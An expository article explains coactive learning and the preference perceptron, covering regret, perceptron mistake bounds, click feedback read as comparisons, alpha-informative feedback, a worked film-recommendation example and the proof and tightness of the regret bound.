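# Coactive learning and the preference perceptron: learning what a user wants from improved answers

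## What online learning offered before 2011

Coactive learning is a form of online learning, in which a machine learning system learns while in use, one case at a time. The system proposes something, a person improves on it, and the system uses the difference to work out what the person wants. Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims, computer scientists then at Cornell University, formulated it in 2011 and 2012, mostly from existing ideas.

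*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) uses web search as its standard example. A user types a query, and the search engine returns the ranking [A, B, C, D]. The user clicks only on B and D. One can infer that the ranking [B, D, A, C] would have suited this user better. It is probably not the best possible ranking, since a document far down the list that the user never scrolled to may be better than all four. The user also didn't give either ranking a score. A film service gets similar feedback when it recommends film A and the customer browses and rents film B, as does a machine translation system when a reader fixes a few phrases and leaves the rest.

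The query here is the *context* in round t, written x_t. The ranking on the screen is the *object* that the system proposes, y_t. The improved ranking is ȳ_t, and the best possible ranking for that query is y*_t. In each round of online learning, the system receives a context, proposes an object, gets feedback, and adjusts itself before the next context arrives. There is no separate training phase, so early mistakes affect real users.

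### Utility, features and the argmax step

*Utility* is a number U(x, y) for how good the object y is for the user in the context x. The system never observes this number, and the user need not be able to state it. The theory assumes only that the user's preferences are based on some such number.

To learn anything about utility from one query that will help with the next, the system needs a common description of queries and rankings. A *feature map* φ supplies it, by turning a context and an object into a list of d numbers. For a single document these might be the number of words that it shares with the query, the number that it shares in its title, and a measure of how many other pages link to it, which are among the features that Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, suggested in 2002. Utility is then assumed to be *linear* in the features:

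U(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y)

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The system has to learn the true weights w*. In *Coactive Learning*, the later journal version of the theory, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) specify that the system has access to φ, but neither the system nor the user has access to w*. They also assume that the length of the feature list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, never exceeds some constant R.

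Linearity is a strong assumption. If a user cares about something that φ leaves out, no setting of the weights will capture it. The model can represent an interaction between two features only if the designer has added a feature for their combination.

At round t the system holds a current guess w_t at the weights. It proposes the object with the highest score under that guess:

y_t = the y that maximizes w_t · φ(x_t, y)

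This is the *argmax step*. It is trivial with five candidate films, but ten documents have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many for a search engine to score one by one. For some kinds of object, though not all, a careful choice of φ avoids scoring every candidate. If a ranking's features are the sum of its documents' features, with higher places weighted more, then sorting the documents by their individual scores gives the top-scoring ranking. Similarly, the Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence of labels for the words in a sentence without listing every sequence.

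### Regret

The usual yardstick for an online learner is *regret*: what the user lost because the system proposed y_t and not the best object. Over T rounds, the cumulative regret is

Σ (U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)), summed over t = 1, …, T

and the average regret is that sum divided by T.

A good online learner's average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Its cumulative regret can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T. Suppose the cumulative regret equals 10√T. After 100 rounds, the user has lost 100 units of utility in all, or 1 per round. After 10,000 rounds, the total has risen to 1,000, but the average has fallen to 0.1. At this rate, halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds.

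Average regret can vanish even if the learned weights are wrong, because regret measures only the quality of the proposals. If the choice of answer never depends on some feature, its weight can stay wrong forever without adding regret. The system can also give an occasional bad answer late on, as long as such answers become rare or only slightly bad. Because a system in this setting never observes U, it cannot compute its own regret, but a theorem can bound it and an experimenter who knows the utilities can measure it.

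### The classical perceptron

The oldest algorithm of this family is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958 for sorting points into two classes. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives it in nine lines. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero. For each new point, it predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum, then receives the true class. It changes the weights only if the prediction was wrong, adding the point to them if the true class is positive and subtracting it if the true class is negative.

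With more than two labels, the sign no longer suffices. Crammer and Singer (2003), in *Ultraconservative Online Algorithms for Multiclass Problems*, studied learners that keep one weight vector for each label and predict the label with the highest score. Collins, in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, had by then gone further and applied the perceptron to whole structures, such as the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. His version proposes the structure with the highest score and, if it is wrong, makes the update

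w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, y*_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

In Collins's example, the current weights mislabel "saw" as a noun in the sentence "the man saw the dog". The features count triples of neighbouring labels and pairs of a word with its label. The update adds 1 to the weights for "saw" as a verb and for the three triples that contain the verb, and subtracts 1 from the weights for "saw" as a noun and for the three corresponding triples. Features that the two labellings share cancel out. The method is crude, but Collins reported 11.9% fewer errors in part-of-speech labelling than a maximum-entropy model, then a very popular choice for the task, and 5.1% fewer in finding noun phrases.

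Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, bounds the number of mistakes the perceptron can make on data with a *margin*. For structures, a margin δ means that some weight vector u of length 1 scores every correct object at least δ above every wrong one for the same context. The proof tracks two quantities over M mistakes.

The first quantity is how far w_t has moved in the direction of u. After each mistake, the update adds the features of the correct object to the weights and subtracts those of a wrong one. By the definition of the margin, this moves the weights at least δ further along u, so after M mistakes they have moved at least Mδ in that direction.

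The second is the length of w_t. At each mistake, w_t scored the wrong object at least as high as the correct one, so the inner product of w_t and the added vector is at most zero. The added vector has length at most 2R, because it is the difference of two vectors of length at most R. The squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most 4R² per mistake, and after M mistakes the length is at most 2R√M.

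No vector reaches further in one direction than its whole length. So Mδ ≤ 2R√M, which gives

M ≤ 4R²/δ²

With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 400 mistakes, however long the sequence of examples. The constant in the bound varies with the set-up. Collins uses R for the length of the difference and gets R²/δ². *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) restates the bound as 2R²/γ² for one weight vector per label, where γ is the margin.

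The bound does not depend on the dimension of the data, as Hardt and Recht point out in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Collins stresses that it does not depend on the number of candidates either, which for sentences can grow exponentially with length. That makes the method plausible for rankings too. When no weights separate the data perfectly, Collins proves a similar bound with an extra term for how far the examples fall short of the margin.

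For the search engine, though, the perceptron has two drawbacks. Its update requires the correct object, y*_t, which the user who clicked on B and D never supplied. Counting mistakes also gives a ranking with two neighbours swapped the same weight as one that is completely reversed. Regret measured in terms of utility would distinguish the two.

### What kinds of feedback the theory could use

Other branches of online learning required other kinds of feedback. The table compares four of them. The first three rows follow a comparison by Shivaswamy and Joachims, and the last describes the setting of Collins's perceptron.

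| Setting | What the system chooses | What it then learns |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with expert advice | one action | the value of every action |
| Multi-armed bandits | one action | the value of the chosen action |
| Dueling bandits | two actions | which of the two is better |
| Supervised structured prediction | one object | the best object |

Expert advice gives the learner the most information of these, but it is the least realistic for search because it would require a value for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten documents. A bandit learner (named after slot machines, whose levers are the "arms") needs only one value per round. But the values must be on a consistent scale, and people are poor at rating things consistently. The same person may give a ranking a 7 today and a 5 tomorrow.

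Dueling bandits were a response to this problem. In *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (2009), Yue, Broder and colleagues restricted the learner to noisy comparisons between pairs of options. They had in mind things like the taste of food or the quality of search results, which have no natural scale but are easy to compare. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the formal version in their survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). There are K actions with a fixed order from best to worst, and a better action i beats a worse action j with probability ½ + Δ(i, j), where Δ(i, j) is positive. Each round's regret is the sum of the amounts by which the best action would be favoured over each of the two chosen actions. The lowest achievable regret over T rounds grows in proportion to (K/Δ) log T, where Δ is the smallest gap between any two actions.

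Growth with log T is very slow, so this is a strong result, but the factor K is a problem when the actions are whole rankings. A more important limitation is that the system picks both options in each comparison, so it can find out whether a different ranking would be better only by generating that ranking and showing it to the user. In the search example, the second ranking came from the user, who had looked around and found something better without being prompted.

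Supervised structured prediction can handle rankings and sentences, but it requires the user to provide the best one. To do this, the user must perform the argmax over all possible objects by hand. Few people would do this for a web search, and many could not.

No existing theory fit a common kind of feedback, in which the user reveals a better object but neither the best one nor a score. One could run the perceptron by treating the better object as the correct one, but Novikoff's argument requires the returned object to beat every alternative by a margin. An improved ranking may beat only the one on the screen, perhaps by very little, and the same user might improve the same ranking differently next week. Some methods learned from pairs of examples, but as Shivaswamy and Joachims note, they assumed that the examples were independent draws from one fixed distribution and typically learned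 from them in a single batch. That assumption fits poorly when a system's own proposals shape the feedback it receives.

### Why a click counts as a comparison

By the mid-2000s there was good evidence that clicks could not serve as scores. Joachims cited records from a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University that had run three ranking methods. People judged the methods to be substantially different in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was about 6 for all three. Users scan the top of the list and click whatever looks most promising there, so a click shows that a link was better than its neighbours but gives little evidence of whether it was good.

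He proposed treating the clicks as comparisons. A user who reads from the top down and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 must have seen link 2 and decided against it before clicking on link 3. Link 3 is therefore probably better than link 2, and link 7 is probably better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, checked this by tracking the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions. On average, the students did read from top to bottom, but they also trusted Google more than they should have. On unaltered result pages where a student clicked just one of the top two links, the first link got 19 of 20 clicks when independent judges rated it higher, and still got 5 of 7 when they rated the second higher. These samples are tiny, but students still favoured the top link when the experimenters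 secretly swapped the two. Clicks also depended on the surrounding links, since students clicked on less relevant links on average when Google's results were in reverse order.

Comparisons were much more reliable. A preference for a clicked link over a skipped link above it agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for the judges' agreement with each other. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change this accuracy. One reason is that the rule only produces preferences that go against the order on the screen, so blind trust in the search engine cannot generate them. The subjects were students at one university, most of whom already used Google as their main search engine, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other users.

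When a user clicks on B and D in the ranking [A, B, C, D], the rule gives three comparisons: B over A, D over A, and D over C. The rankings [B, D, A, C] and [D, B, C, A] both satisfy all three, and the clicks give no way to choose between them.

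## The coactive learning setting, 2011–2012

In *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011) formalized the problem of learning from improved rankings like these. The short November 2011 preprint defines a round, the regret and a condition on feedback quality. It also presents the preference perceptron, the simplest algorithm for the problem, and its regret bound.

Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced the name "coactive learning" the next year, in a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They kept the protocol, the algorithm and the bound, and proved that no algorithm can beat the bound's rate in general. Most of their additions were about the user. They explained how a person might come up with the improved object, and spelled out a weaker condition on feedback that the preprint had mentioned but left out for lack of space. They also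 used recorded clicks to check whether the rankings inferred from those clicks were better.

### One round

Round t has four steps:

1. The system receives a context x_t, such as a query.
2. It proposes the object y_t that scores highest under its current weights.
3. The user returns an object ȳ_t with U(x_t, ȳ_t) > U(x_t, y_t), if a better object exists.
4. The system adjusts its weights using x_t, y_t and ȳ_t, and the next round begins.

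"Returns" is used loosely here. Someone who corrects a translation returns a new text, but a web searcher only clicks, and the system has to construct ȳ_t from the clicks by some rule. If the rule is bad, the result counts in the theory as bad feedback from the user.

The regret for a round depends on what the system proposed, not on what the user ended up with. If a customer ignores a poor recommendation and finds an excellent film by browsing, the round still adds the full regret of the poor recommendation.

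The protocol doesn't restrict how contexts arrive. They need not come from a fixed distribution, and Shivaswamy and Joachims point out in the 2015 journal version that every round may bring a new context. The system therefore can't rely on memorizing the right answer to each query.

### A user who searches part of the space

A user can improve on the system's answer without being able to find the best one. Shivaswamy and Joachims explain that the user can recognize a better object but can't search the whole space of objects, which is huge. The system can do that search but doesn't know the utility function.

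They model the user as *boundedly rational*, meaning that the user chooses sensibly from a limited set of options:

ȳ_t = the y in Ȳ_t that maximizes U(x_t, y), at least approximately

Ȳ_t is the part of the space that the user looks at, which the user determines by browsing, scrolling or rewording the query. Suppose a film service recommends a film with utility 0.5 for a customer, who then looks through 20 others and rents the best of them, with utility 0.7. The catalogue may also contain a film with utility 0.9 that the customer never came across. On another evening the same customer might look at a different 20 and rent something else.

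If Ȳ_t includes the system's own proposal and the user picks the best object in it, the feedback cannot be worse than the proposal. The word "approximately" allows for mistakes in the user's choice.

The idea had a precedent in research on clicks. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) borrowed from the economic theory of revealed preference, in which a consumer's purchases reveal a utility function that nobody can observe directly. It combined this theory with evidence that people often click before evaluating all the options.

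### How much better the feedback has to be

A guarantee on regret requires more than a ranking that is merely better than the proposed one. Suppose the proposed ranking has utility 0.6 and the best one has 1.0, a gap of 0.4. A user who returns a ranking with utility 0.6001 satisfies step 3, but a system that gets only such tiny improvements could keep proposing poor rankings for a very long time.

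Feedback is *strictly α-informative* if, for some fixed α above 0 and at most 1, every round satisfies

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α (U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t))

In other words, the user closes at least a fraction α of the gap. With α = 0.5, the user above must return a ranking with utility 0.8 or more. If the proposal has utility 0.9, then 0.95 is enough, so the required improvement shrinks as the system gets better. With α = 1, the user must return a best object every time, as in supervised structured prediction.

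The strict condition is fragile because a single round can ruin it. A user who closes 80% of the gap in 999 rounds and 1% of it in one round is strictly α-informative only for α up to 0.01. To allow for such lapses, Shivaswamy and Joachims add a *slack* ξ_t, which is zero or positive:

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α (U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)) − ξ_t

The slack ξ_t is the amount by which the feedback in round t falls short of the required improvement. Feedback that satisfies this version is called simply *α-informative*. In the example with a gap of 0.4 and α = 0.5, the required improvement is 0.2, so if a user improves the ranking by only 0.04, ξ_t is 0.16.

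The journal version replaces "≥" with "=" and allows negative slack. When the user does better than α requires, the slack for that round is negative and offsets positive slack from rounds where the user falls short. The preprint also used an equality but did not allow negative slack. Taken literally, that made α the largest fraction of the gap a user could close, so the definition excluded a user who closed 80% of the gap when α was 0.5.

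The table covers five rounds, each with a gap of 0.4. For the 2012 definition, it shows the smallest slack that satisfies the inequality.

| What the user does | Change in utility | Slack at α = 0.5 (2012) | Slack at α = 0.5 (2015) | Slack at α = 0.1 (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes 80% of the gap | +0.32 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Closes half of it | +0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closes a tenth of it | +0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
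| Leaves the answer alone | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Makes the answer worse | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the total slack under the 2012 definition from 0.66 to 0.18. But the regret bound divides the average slack by α, so the slack in these five rounds adds more to the bound on average regret at α = 0.1 (0.36) than at α = 0.5 (0.264).

### Feedback that is good on average

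People are also inconsistent. The same user, shown the same ranking for the same query, may improve it one day and spoil it the next. *Expected α-informative* feedback has to meet the condition only on average over what the user might do:

E_t[U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] ≥ α (U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)) − ξ̄_t

E_t is the average over the user's possible responses to the proposal y_t in the context x_t, and ξ̄_t is the slack that remains after averaging. For example, with the same gap of 0.4, a user might improve the ranking by 0.3 three times out of four and make it worse by 0.1 the fourth time. The average change is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is half the gap. This user is expected α-informative at α = 0.5 with no slack, even though one response in four makes the ranking worse. Because the assumption is weaker, the guarantee covers only the expected regret, and the regret in an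 unlucky run can exceed the bound.

Averaging only helps with errors that cancel out. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), which applies the definition to robot arms, uses the slack to account for the remaining error, which is the bias in the feedback. A user who consistently overlooks the same kind of good answer is biased in this sense, and more rounds won't correct that bias.

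### What α is for

The system doesn't need to know α, because the preference perceptron uses neither α nor the slack. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe α as a tool for analysis. Their bound holds for every α from just above 0 up to 1, with the slack calculated to match, so one can choose the α that gives the lowest bound after the fact. In a live system, though, nobody could calculate that α, because doing so requires the true utilities.

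α-informative feedback with slack assumes almost nothing about people. With enough slack, the inequality holds for any user, including one who answers at random or tries to mislead the system. The important quantity is the size of the slack, which depends on the actual users and on how utility is defined. The same clicks can look good under one measure of utility and poor under another.

### Uncorrected answers and small steps

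If the user leaves a poor answer unchanged, then ȳ_t = y_t and the improvement is zero, so the slack must be at least α times the gap. With a gap of 0.4 and α = 0.5, the slack is at least 0.2. A smaller α lowers this minimum slack but not its contribution to the bound, which divides slack by α. The uncorrected answer still adds its whole gap of 0.4 to the sum over rounds.

The system learns nothing from such a round because the two objects are identical. It also can't tell whether the user left the answer alone because fixing it was too much trouble or because it was already the best possible, in which case the gap and the slack are both zero.

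A user who makes only small corrections is less of a problem, provided that the corrections keep coming. Say the user always improves the object by at least some fixed step ε, and the largest gap in any round is G. The fraction closed in a round is at least ε divided by that round's gap, and therefore at least ε/G. The feedback is then strictly α-informative with

α ≥ ε/G

If ε is 0.05 and the largest gap, G, is 1, then α is at least 0.05. This bound is conservative, since the same step closes half the gap when the gap is 0.1. In the linear model, G is at most 2R times the length of w*, because two feature vectors of length at most R are at most 2R apart. So a fixed step always guarantees a positive α.

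The argument breaks down when the gap is smaller than ε, because no improvement of that size exists. This isn't a problem if the user then returns the best object. But a user who stops correcting leaves a gap of less than ε each time, and the bound on average regret may never fall below that level. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, study a similar expert, who makes a series of small changes as long as each adds at least a minimum amount of utility. This minimum represents the effort of making a change.

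### Testing the assumption on real clicks

Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed data from 16 students in the Cornell eye-tracking study to find out whether clicks yield better rankings in practice. Joachims and colleagues had reported the study more fully in the 2007 article. Five of its 10 questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and the other five asked for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York.

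The experimenters had randomly assigned each student to see Google's results in their normal order, with the top two swapped, or in reverse order.

Students often reworded a query before they found an answer, so the analysis grouped all of a student's queries on one question into a *query chain*. The average chain had 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks. Shivaswamy and Joachims took the ranking from the first query as y_t and built ȳ_t by moving to the top every result the student clicked anywhere in the chain. If a search for "oed" got no clicks and the student then searched for "oxford english dictionary" and clicked a result, that result would go to the top of the ranking for "oed".

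The researchers needed a stand-in for utility to compare the two rankings. Five student assessors ranked the results from each chain by relevance, and the researchers converted these ranks into scores from 0 to 5. They then added up the scores of the top ten results in each ranking, giving less weight to results in lower places. This standard measure in search research is called discounted cumulative gain.

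By this measure the inferred ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. The two tied on the remaining 30% or so, and in 88% of these ties the rankings were identical because the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing. Shivaswamy and Joachims note that a system can easily detect and discard these cases. They can still be harmful, because if the original ranking wasn't the best one, each is an uncorrected answer with slack.

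The lead of 60% over 10% is convincing evidence of the direction of the effect. If all 16 students answered all 10 questions, there were 160 chains, with roughly 96 improvements and 16 deteriorations. Shivaswamy and Joachims report p < 0.0001 from a sign test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The test treats the chains as independent, but chains from the same student or on the same question are not. In the 2007 article, Joachims and colleagues had cautioned that their tests made a similar assumption about preferences from the same query. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the p-value implies, but with six improvements for every deterioration, the direction would remain convincing even if the uncertainty were considerably larger.

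The comparison between conditions is much weaker evidence. Shivaswamy and Joachims conclude that students gave accurate feedback whether the original ranking was good or bad. They suggest, plausibly, that a bad ranking makes good results harder to find but is also easier to improve on. However, each condition had only about a third of the students, or five or six people, which is enough to rule out a complete collapse in feedback quality but not a moderate drop.

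The 2007 article gives one reason to suspect such a drop for some kinds of comparison. When students clicked on a result from a later query after skipping one from an earlier query, judges preferred the clicked result 84.5% of the time in the normal condition but 54.6% in the reversed condition, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Joachims and colleagues suggest that students could no longer see the earlier results and had to compare from memory. Clicks were more dependable when they followed a query with no clicks. Judges preferred the clicked result to the top result of that earlier query 83.9% of the time overall, and well above chance in all three conditions.

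The reanalysis tested only whether the inferred ranking was better, the condition in step 3. It did not estimate α, so it did not show how much of the gap a typical searcher closes. It also used the assessors' scores in place of the students' own utility, and in the 2007 article judges agreed on only 82.5% of comparisons between result summaries and 86.4% between full pages. The students were answering set questions, half of which targeted a particular page. People searching for their own purposes, without a known right answer, might click less carefully or give up sooner.

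## The preference perceptron and its regret guarantee, 2012

The preference perceptron is Collins's structured perceptron with one substitution. Collins adds the features of the correct object to the weights, while the preference perceptron adds those of whatever object the user returned. The whole algorithm takes five lines:

1. Set all d weights to zero, so that w_1 = 0.
2. In round t, receive the context x_t.
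3. Propose the object y_t that maximizes w_t · φ(x_t, y).
4. Receive the user's object ȳ_t.
5. Set w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t) and return to line 2.

Line 5 raises the weight of every feature whose value is higher in the returned object than in the proposed one, and lowers the weight of every feature whose value is lower.

The preference perceptron has nothing to tune. Most online algorithms have a step size that controls how far each update moves the weights, but here a step size would make no difference. The weights start at zero, so making every update ten times larger would make all later weights ten times larger, and the same object would still come out on top. The weights (0.6, 0.3) and (6, 3), for example, rank objects the same way. Sakaue (2026) similarly concludes in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*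 that a user's choices can reveal the direction of the true weights but never their length.

### A worked example

Suppose a film service has three films and describes each by two features, action and humour. The customer's true weights are w* = (0.6, 0.8), so humour matters somewhat more than action.

| Film | Action | Humour | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
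| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

B is the best film for this customer, and the service has to find that out from the customer's choices.

| Round | Weights | Scores of A, B, C | Proposed | Returned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | A | C | 0.36 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.9) | −1, −0.26, 0.81 | C | B | 0.24 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.20, 0.20, 0.54 | C | B | 0.24 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.60, 0.66, 0.27 | B | B | 0 |

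In round 1 all three films tie at zero, and the service happens to propose A. The customer browses, doesn't come across B, and returns C. C is 0.12 better than A, while B is 0.36 better, so returning C closes a third of the gap. The update adds C's features and subtracts A's, which gives the weights (−1, 0.9). These weights penalize action films too heavily, so the service now proposes C.

The customer has found B by round 2 and returns it. But C still scores higher than B after the update, so the service proposes C again in round 3. Goetschalckx and colleagues point out that a perceptron update may fail to correct the mistake that triggered it, or may change the weights far more than necessary. Here, the second correction is enough. From round 4 on, the service proposes B, the customer doesn't change it, and the weights stay the same. Total regret stays at 0.84, so the average over T rounds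 is 0.84/T.

A much simpler system that always proposed the film the customer last returned would have done better. It would have proposed A, then C, then B, for a total regret of 0.60. In the journal version, Shivaswamy and Joachims call it trivial to design algorithms with lower regret when there are finitely many contexts and the feedback is strictly α-informative. The preference perceptron is useful because its weights also apply to new films and queries.

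### Low regret with the wrong utility function

The final weights, (0.6, 0.3), rank the films B, A, C, but the customer ranks them B, C, A. The service still puts A above C, even though the customer returned C in place of A in round 1. The perceptron stores only the running total in its weights, not the past comparisons, and the two later updates outweighed the first.

More rounds with these three films won't fix the error, because the customer has nothing left to correct. B scores highest for any positive weights where action counts between 0.375 and 3 times as much as humour. The true ratio of 0.75 and the learned ratio of 2 are both in that range, so both give zero regret.

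The error starts to matter when the choice of films changes. Suppose B is unavailable for one evening. The service proposes A, which adds 0.12 to the regret, and the customer returns C. The weights move to (−0.4, 1.2), which correctly rank C above A but now also rank C above B. When B becomes available again, the service proposes C, which adds another 0.24, and the customer returns B. The weights are then (0.4, 0.9) and rank all three films correctly for the first time. Total regret has risen to 1.20.

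Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, draw the same distinction for systems that learn from an expert planner's decisions. They look for a sequence of objective functions that lead to decisions about as good as the expert's on average, rather than a single function that matches the expert's own. That is enough for a film service, but not for anyone who wants to read the weights as a description of what the customer values. After round 3, the weight on action is twice the weight on humour, although humour actually matters a third more to the customer than action.

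### Why the average regret shrinks

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that for every α above 0 and up to 1, the preference perceptron satisfies

average regret ≤ (ξ_1 + … + ξ_T)/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

Here ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector, and R, as before, is the maximum length of a feature vector. If the feedback is strictly α-informative, all the slacks are zero and only the √T term remains. With R = ‖w*‖ = 1, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.1 takes 1,600 rounds if α = 0.5 and 40,000 if α = 0.1.

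The proof follows the same plan as Novikoff's. Δ_t denotes the vector φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t) that the perceptron adds in round t.

**The weights grow slowly.** Expanding the square of the new weight vector's length gives

‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + 2 w_t · Δ_t + ‖Δ_t‖²

The system proposed y_t because no object scored higher under w_t, so w_t · Δ_t ≤ 0. As before, ‖Δ_t‖² is at most 4R². Therefore the squared length of the weights grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T.

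Because of the argmax step, every update is either at right angles to the current weights or points partly against them. Without this restriction, the updates could all point the same way, and the length of the weight vector might reach 2RT. This part of the proof assumes nothing about the user, so it holds even if the returned object is terrible.

In the film example, R is 1, and the squared lengths of the weight vector after the three updates are 1.81, 0.40 and 0.45, below the limits of 4, 8 and 12. The vector became shorter in round 2 because the update pointed strongly against it.

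**The weights add up the user's improvements.** Since the weights start at zero, w_{T+1} is simply the sum of all the updates. Taking its inner product with w* turns each update into a difference in utility:

w* · w_{T+1} = Σ (U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t))

This is an equality, so this step doesn't loosen the bound. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.60. The customer's three improvements were 0.12, 0.24 and 0.24, which also sum to 0.60. The system can't compute either side, because w* is unknown to it.

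**Short weights leave little room for improvements.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the inner product of two vectors to the product of their lengths, joins the two results:

Σ (U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)) ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

In the example this reads 0.60 ≤ 0.67 ≤ 3.46.

Users therefore can't keep making large improvements forever. With R = ‖w*‖ = 1, the improvements over 10,000 rounds add up to at most 200, or 0.02 per round. A user who reliably improves poor proposals could have such a small total only if poor proposals had become rare or the remaining gaps small. The definition of α-informative feedback makes this precise. Each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack, so

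α Σ (U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)) − Σ ξ_t ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

Moving the slack to the right and dividing by αT gives the bound.

### How loose the bound is

The customer in the example closed a third of the gap in round 1 and the whole gap in later rounds, so the feedback is strictly α-informative with α = 1/3. For three rounds, the bound on average regret is 3.46. The actual average was 0.28, about a twelfth of the bound. The bound is too loose to be useful after three rounds, because even choosing the worst film every time would have given an average regret of only 0.36.

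With α = 1, the customer's choice in round 1 has a slack of 0.24 and the later rounds have none. The bound for three rounds drops to 1.23, which is still more than four times the actual average regret. If the example continues with B in every round, the bound first falls below 0.36 at round 33, when the actual average is about 0.025.

Cauchy–Schwarz accounts for little of the excess, since 0.60 is close to 0.67. Nearly all of it comes from the limit on the length of the weights, which was 3.46 when the actual length was 0.67. The proof allows for an update of the greatest possible length, at right angles to the weights, in every round, even those with no update. If the user returned a different object in only M of the T rounds, the same argument gives a length of at most 2R√M. M stays at 3 in the example, so with α = 1 the total regret cannot exceed 3.70, however long the service runs.

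The sharper version also limits how often a user has to correct the system. If every correction improves utility by at least ε, then Mε ≤ 2R‖w*‖√M, and so

M ≤ 4R²‖w*‖²/ε²

The smallest correction in the example was 0.12, so the limit is 277 corrections, and the customer made three. The limit has the same form as Novikoff's mistake bound, with ε in place of the margin, but ε only has to separate the returned object from the proposed one.

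Shivaswamy and Joachims observe that the usual mistake bound contains R²‖w‖², while their regret bound contains R‖w*‖. The powers differ because the two bounds limit different kinds of quantity. Doubling all utilities doubles the regret and ‖w*‖ but doesn't change the number of corrections. In the formula for M, the doubling of ‖w*‖ and of ε cancels out.

As with the classical perceptron, adding candidates or features leaves the bound unchanged, provided that R and ‖w*‖ stay the same.

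### When the feedback is good only on average

The proof needs few changes for a user who sometimes makes the answer worse. If the feedback is α-informative in expectation, Shivaswamy and Joachims obtain

E[average regret] ≤ (ξ̄_1 + … + ξ̄_T)/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

where E is the average over everything the user might do. The inequality w_t · Δ_t ≤ 0 holds for every response, good or bad, so it also holds on average, and the expected squared length of the weights is at most 4R²T. Their expected length is then at most 2R√T, because an average length never exceeds the square root of the average squared length. The rest of the proof goes through with averages in place of sums.

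Random mistakes therefore don't weaken the bound as long as they cancel out. The bound guarantees an expected average regret of 0.1 after 1,600 rounds whether a user closes exactly half the gap every time or closes half on average while making one answer in four worse. Because regret is never negative, Markov's inequality limits the chance of a run with at least ten times the guaranteed average regret to one in ten when there is no slack. This is weak protection for an individual customer, but it is adequate for a service that averages over many.

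### A case in which no algorithm does better

Shivaswamy and Joachims also construct a sequence of T rounds, using T features, that defeats every coactive learning algorithm. In round t, the context e_t has a 1 in position t and zeros everywhere else, and the system has to answer +1 or −1. The feature map multiplies the context by the answer, so round t involves only feature t, and nothing from earlier rounds helps.

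Whatever the system answers, the opposite is correct. The true weights are

w* = (−y_1/√T, −y_2/√T, …, −y_T/√T)

This vector has length 1. The user returns the opposite answer each time, which is the best possible feedback, with α = 1 and no slack. The correct answer has utility 1/√T and the system's answer has utility −1/√T, so the system loses

2/√T per round

Over 10,000 rounds, that is a loss of 0.02 per round, or 200 in total. Randomizing the answers could at most halve this loss. If coin flips determine the signs of w* in advance, any system is wrong half the time on average and loses 1/√T per round.

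Shivaswamy and Joachims claim only that the upper bound's dependence on T can't be improved in general, but the construction matches the bound exactly. When R, ‖w*‖ and α are all 1, 2R‖w*‖/(α√T) is also 2/√T. Every inequality in the proof becomes an equality. Each update has length 2 and is at right angles to all earlier ones, so the weights reach length 2√T. Goetschalckx and colleagues note that the same example attains their bound on the expert's effort, which has the same form as the limit on M above. With ε = 2/√T, that limit is T corrections in T rounds.

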